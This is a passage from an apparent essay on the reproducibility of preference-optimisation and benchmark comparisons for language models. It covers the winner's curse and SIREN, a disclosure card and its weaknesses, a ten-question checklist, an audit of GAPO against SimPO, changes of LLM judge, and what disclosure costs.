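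| Questions and search | Naive difference | Naive correct | SIREN difference | SIREN correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 21 of 44 | −0.01 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 33 of 44 | −0.05 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 15 of 44 | 0.08 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 40 of 44 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 |

The reference value comes from applying SIREN's own weighting rule to the same scores with 100,000 random splits, so SIREN was almost bound to be close to it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target instead, the average error was 0.22 points for the naive score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right in 165 of 176 cases. That comparison has the opposite fault, because it treats the observed questions as the whole population and so can't show whether the winner was lucky on those questions.

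A simulation with equally good candidates is a fairer test, because both methods then estimate the same value. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The winner's curse is therefore real, but a paper comparing SimPO with DPO usually makes a claim about one chosen model per method, and a single test on unused prompts checks that claim directly. SIREN is more useful when the claim concerns a whole search procedure and spare prompts are scarce. It also treats the completed search as fixed, so its interval leaves out variation from retraining.

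### A disclosure card and its weakness

In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card to accompany any benchmark score. It has six parts:

- the value of every setting, including a hash of the model's weights
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of alternative settings
- how often the model's pass or fail result changes at a threshold set by someone else
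- how stable the ranking is among a stated list of models
- a list of what nobody varied.

Li and colleagues admit that a developer who chooses the set of alternatives can game the card. In their own data, for example, the highest reversal rate between two models on CrowS-Pairs falls from 0.25 to 0 if the developer leaves out the step-by-step prompt template. The card could then truthfully report no reversals, although ties would still leave the full ranking uncertain. They suggest that an authority other than the developer would need to control an official version of the card.

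They also openly say that they chose the pass thresholds and the results to highlight after seeing the data. Their paper came with a list of files to release later, but the files were not included.

### Ten questions for a published comparison

The questions below run roughly from the quickest to answer to the slowest.

| Question | Sign of trouble | What the published tables allow |
|---|---|---|
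| 1. Which number supports the main claim? | "Up to", or one starting model | List all the gains and find the median |
| 2. Did the authors train the baselines themselves? | Baseline scores identical to an older paper's | Compare the two papers |
| 3. How much tuning did each method get? | A search described only for the new method | Estimate the advantage of extra trials |
| 4. Which data decided the settings? | The reported benchmark | Recalculate the gain at the settings not chosen |
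| 5. How many training runs are there? | One, or only the seed used in development | Average the new seeds |
| 6. How did the models generate answers? | No temperature, length limit or template | Nothing |
| 7. Which judge version gave the verdicts? | Just "GPT-4", or a retired version | Check shutdown dates |
| 8. Does answer length matter? | Only one win rate, or no average lengths | Compare the raw and length-controlled gains |
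| 9. Could chance explain the gain? | No error bars | Estimate the standard error from the win rates and number of prompts |
| 10. What is missing? | A usual benchmark is absent, or appears for only some models | Compare with the tables in related papers |

A paper can have one of these problems and still report a real gain. But if two or three of them could each account for the whole gain, the paper provides little evidence that the gain is real.

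### An audit of GAPO

Cho and colleagues' paper on GAPO is a good one to audit because it reports more than most, including new training seeds, several ablations and a comparison at equal training time.

GAPO beats SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6, 3.0, 2.7 and 1.6 points across four starting models. Its gains over the strongest baseline for each model, which is sometimes α-DPO, are 3.4, 3.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points. The last two gains are well within the usual standard error.

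The DPO and SimPO scores match those in the original SimPO paper to the decimal on all three starting models I can compare, so Cho and colleagues probably copied them.

This would matter if a different judge scored GAPO's answers. For Mistral-Instruct the risk looks small, because GAPO's new SimPO runs scored close to the published figure.

The choice of settings is a bigger concern. Cho and colleagues tried four radii, or sizes, of the small weight change that GAPO uses to test preference pairs. The radius they chose has the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 itself. Subtracting SimPO's score from the win rate at each radius gives the gain at that radius.

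| Radius | Mistral-Instruct, GAPO | Gain over SimPO | Llama-3-Base, GAPO | Gain over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 37.9 | 3.1 | 20.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 (used) | 38.7 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.075 | 37.3 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 37.0 | 2.2 | 20.2 | −0.1 |

GAPO leads at every radius on Mistral-Instruct, but almost all of its gain on Llama-3-Base depends on one setting. The new seeds cover only Mistral-Instruct, so the Llama result could reflect a narrow optimum or one lucky run.

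GAPO also takes about twice as long to train. When SimPO was given a second pass over the data on Mistral-Instruct to match that time, GAPO still led by 2.7 points. The paper does not give the judge's version or the decoding settings, and the code was not yet public. The evidence that GAPO beats SimPO is fairly good for Mistral-Instruct and weak for Llama-3-Base.

### When the judge or scoring rule changes

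Neither conferences nor AI laboratories seem to have a public rule for what to do when a judge changes between model versions. Cho and colleagues' paper ends with the checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The checklist's 16 questions cover experimental details, error bars, computing resources and code, but none is about the judge's version. Authors can therefore complete it properly without naming the judge.

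Benchmark maintainers vary in how fully they disclose changes. In autumn 2026, Arena redefined its score for how reliably models use the command line, which shifted many models' results. It explained the change and promised to publish older results recalculated under the new definition. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that its coding benchmark moved to new software on 8 July and archived several models the same day, but not whether anyone reran the earlier evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Chatbot Arena for removing models without notice and for letting some providers test privately and publish only the scores they selected.

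Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) write in *JudgeArena* that most benchmarks come with their own code and one fixed, closed judge. Their framework runs several benchmarks with interchangeable judges, which can make a change of judge easier to study.

A reasonable rule would be to have the old and new judges evaluate the same saved answers and to publish the gain under each. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one should re-evaluate every method. Scores from different judges should never be combined in a single trend line.

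### What disclosure costs

Publishing the answers takes little storage. At about 2 kilobytes each, 805 answers take up 1.6 megabytes, and the 18 sets in the earlier multiverse plan would need about 29 megabytes. The weights of one 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes.

Saved scores can spare other researchers a lot of computing. Repeating all the *SIREN* experiments takes about 40 GPU-days, but rerunning one of the analyses from the released scores takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Stanford AIMS Lab has published Arena-Hard verdicts for 72 models on all 500 prompts, so anyone can calculate a paired standard error for any two of the models.

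A team with little money should start with the steps that cost almost nothing: writing a dated plan, using separate prompts for tuning, reporting the exact judge and decoding settings, and releasing all answers, verdicts and tuning scores. Next, it should run a second judge on the saved answers, which costs \$16 per pair of answer sets at the prices assumed earlier. Two more training runs per method would cost \$400, and they are more useful than another benchmark if the paper's claim is about the training method. If the team can afford only one of these runs, it should retrain the model with the largest reported gain, because that gain is the most likely to be partly due to luck.
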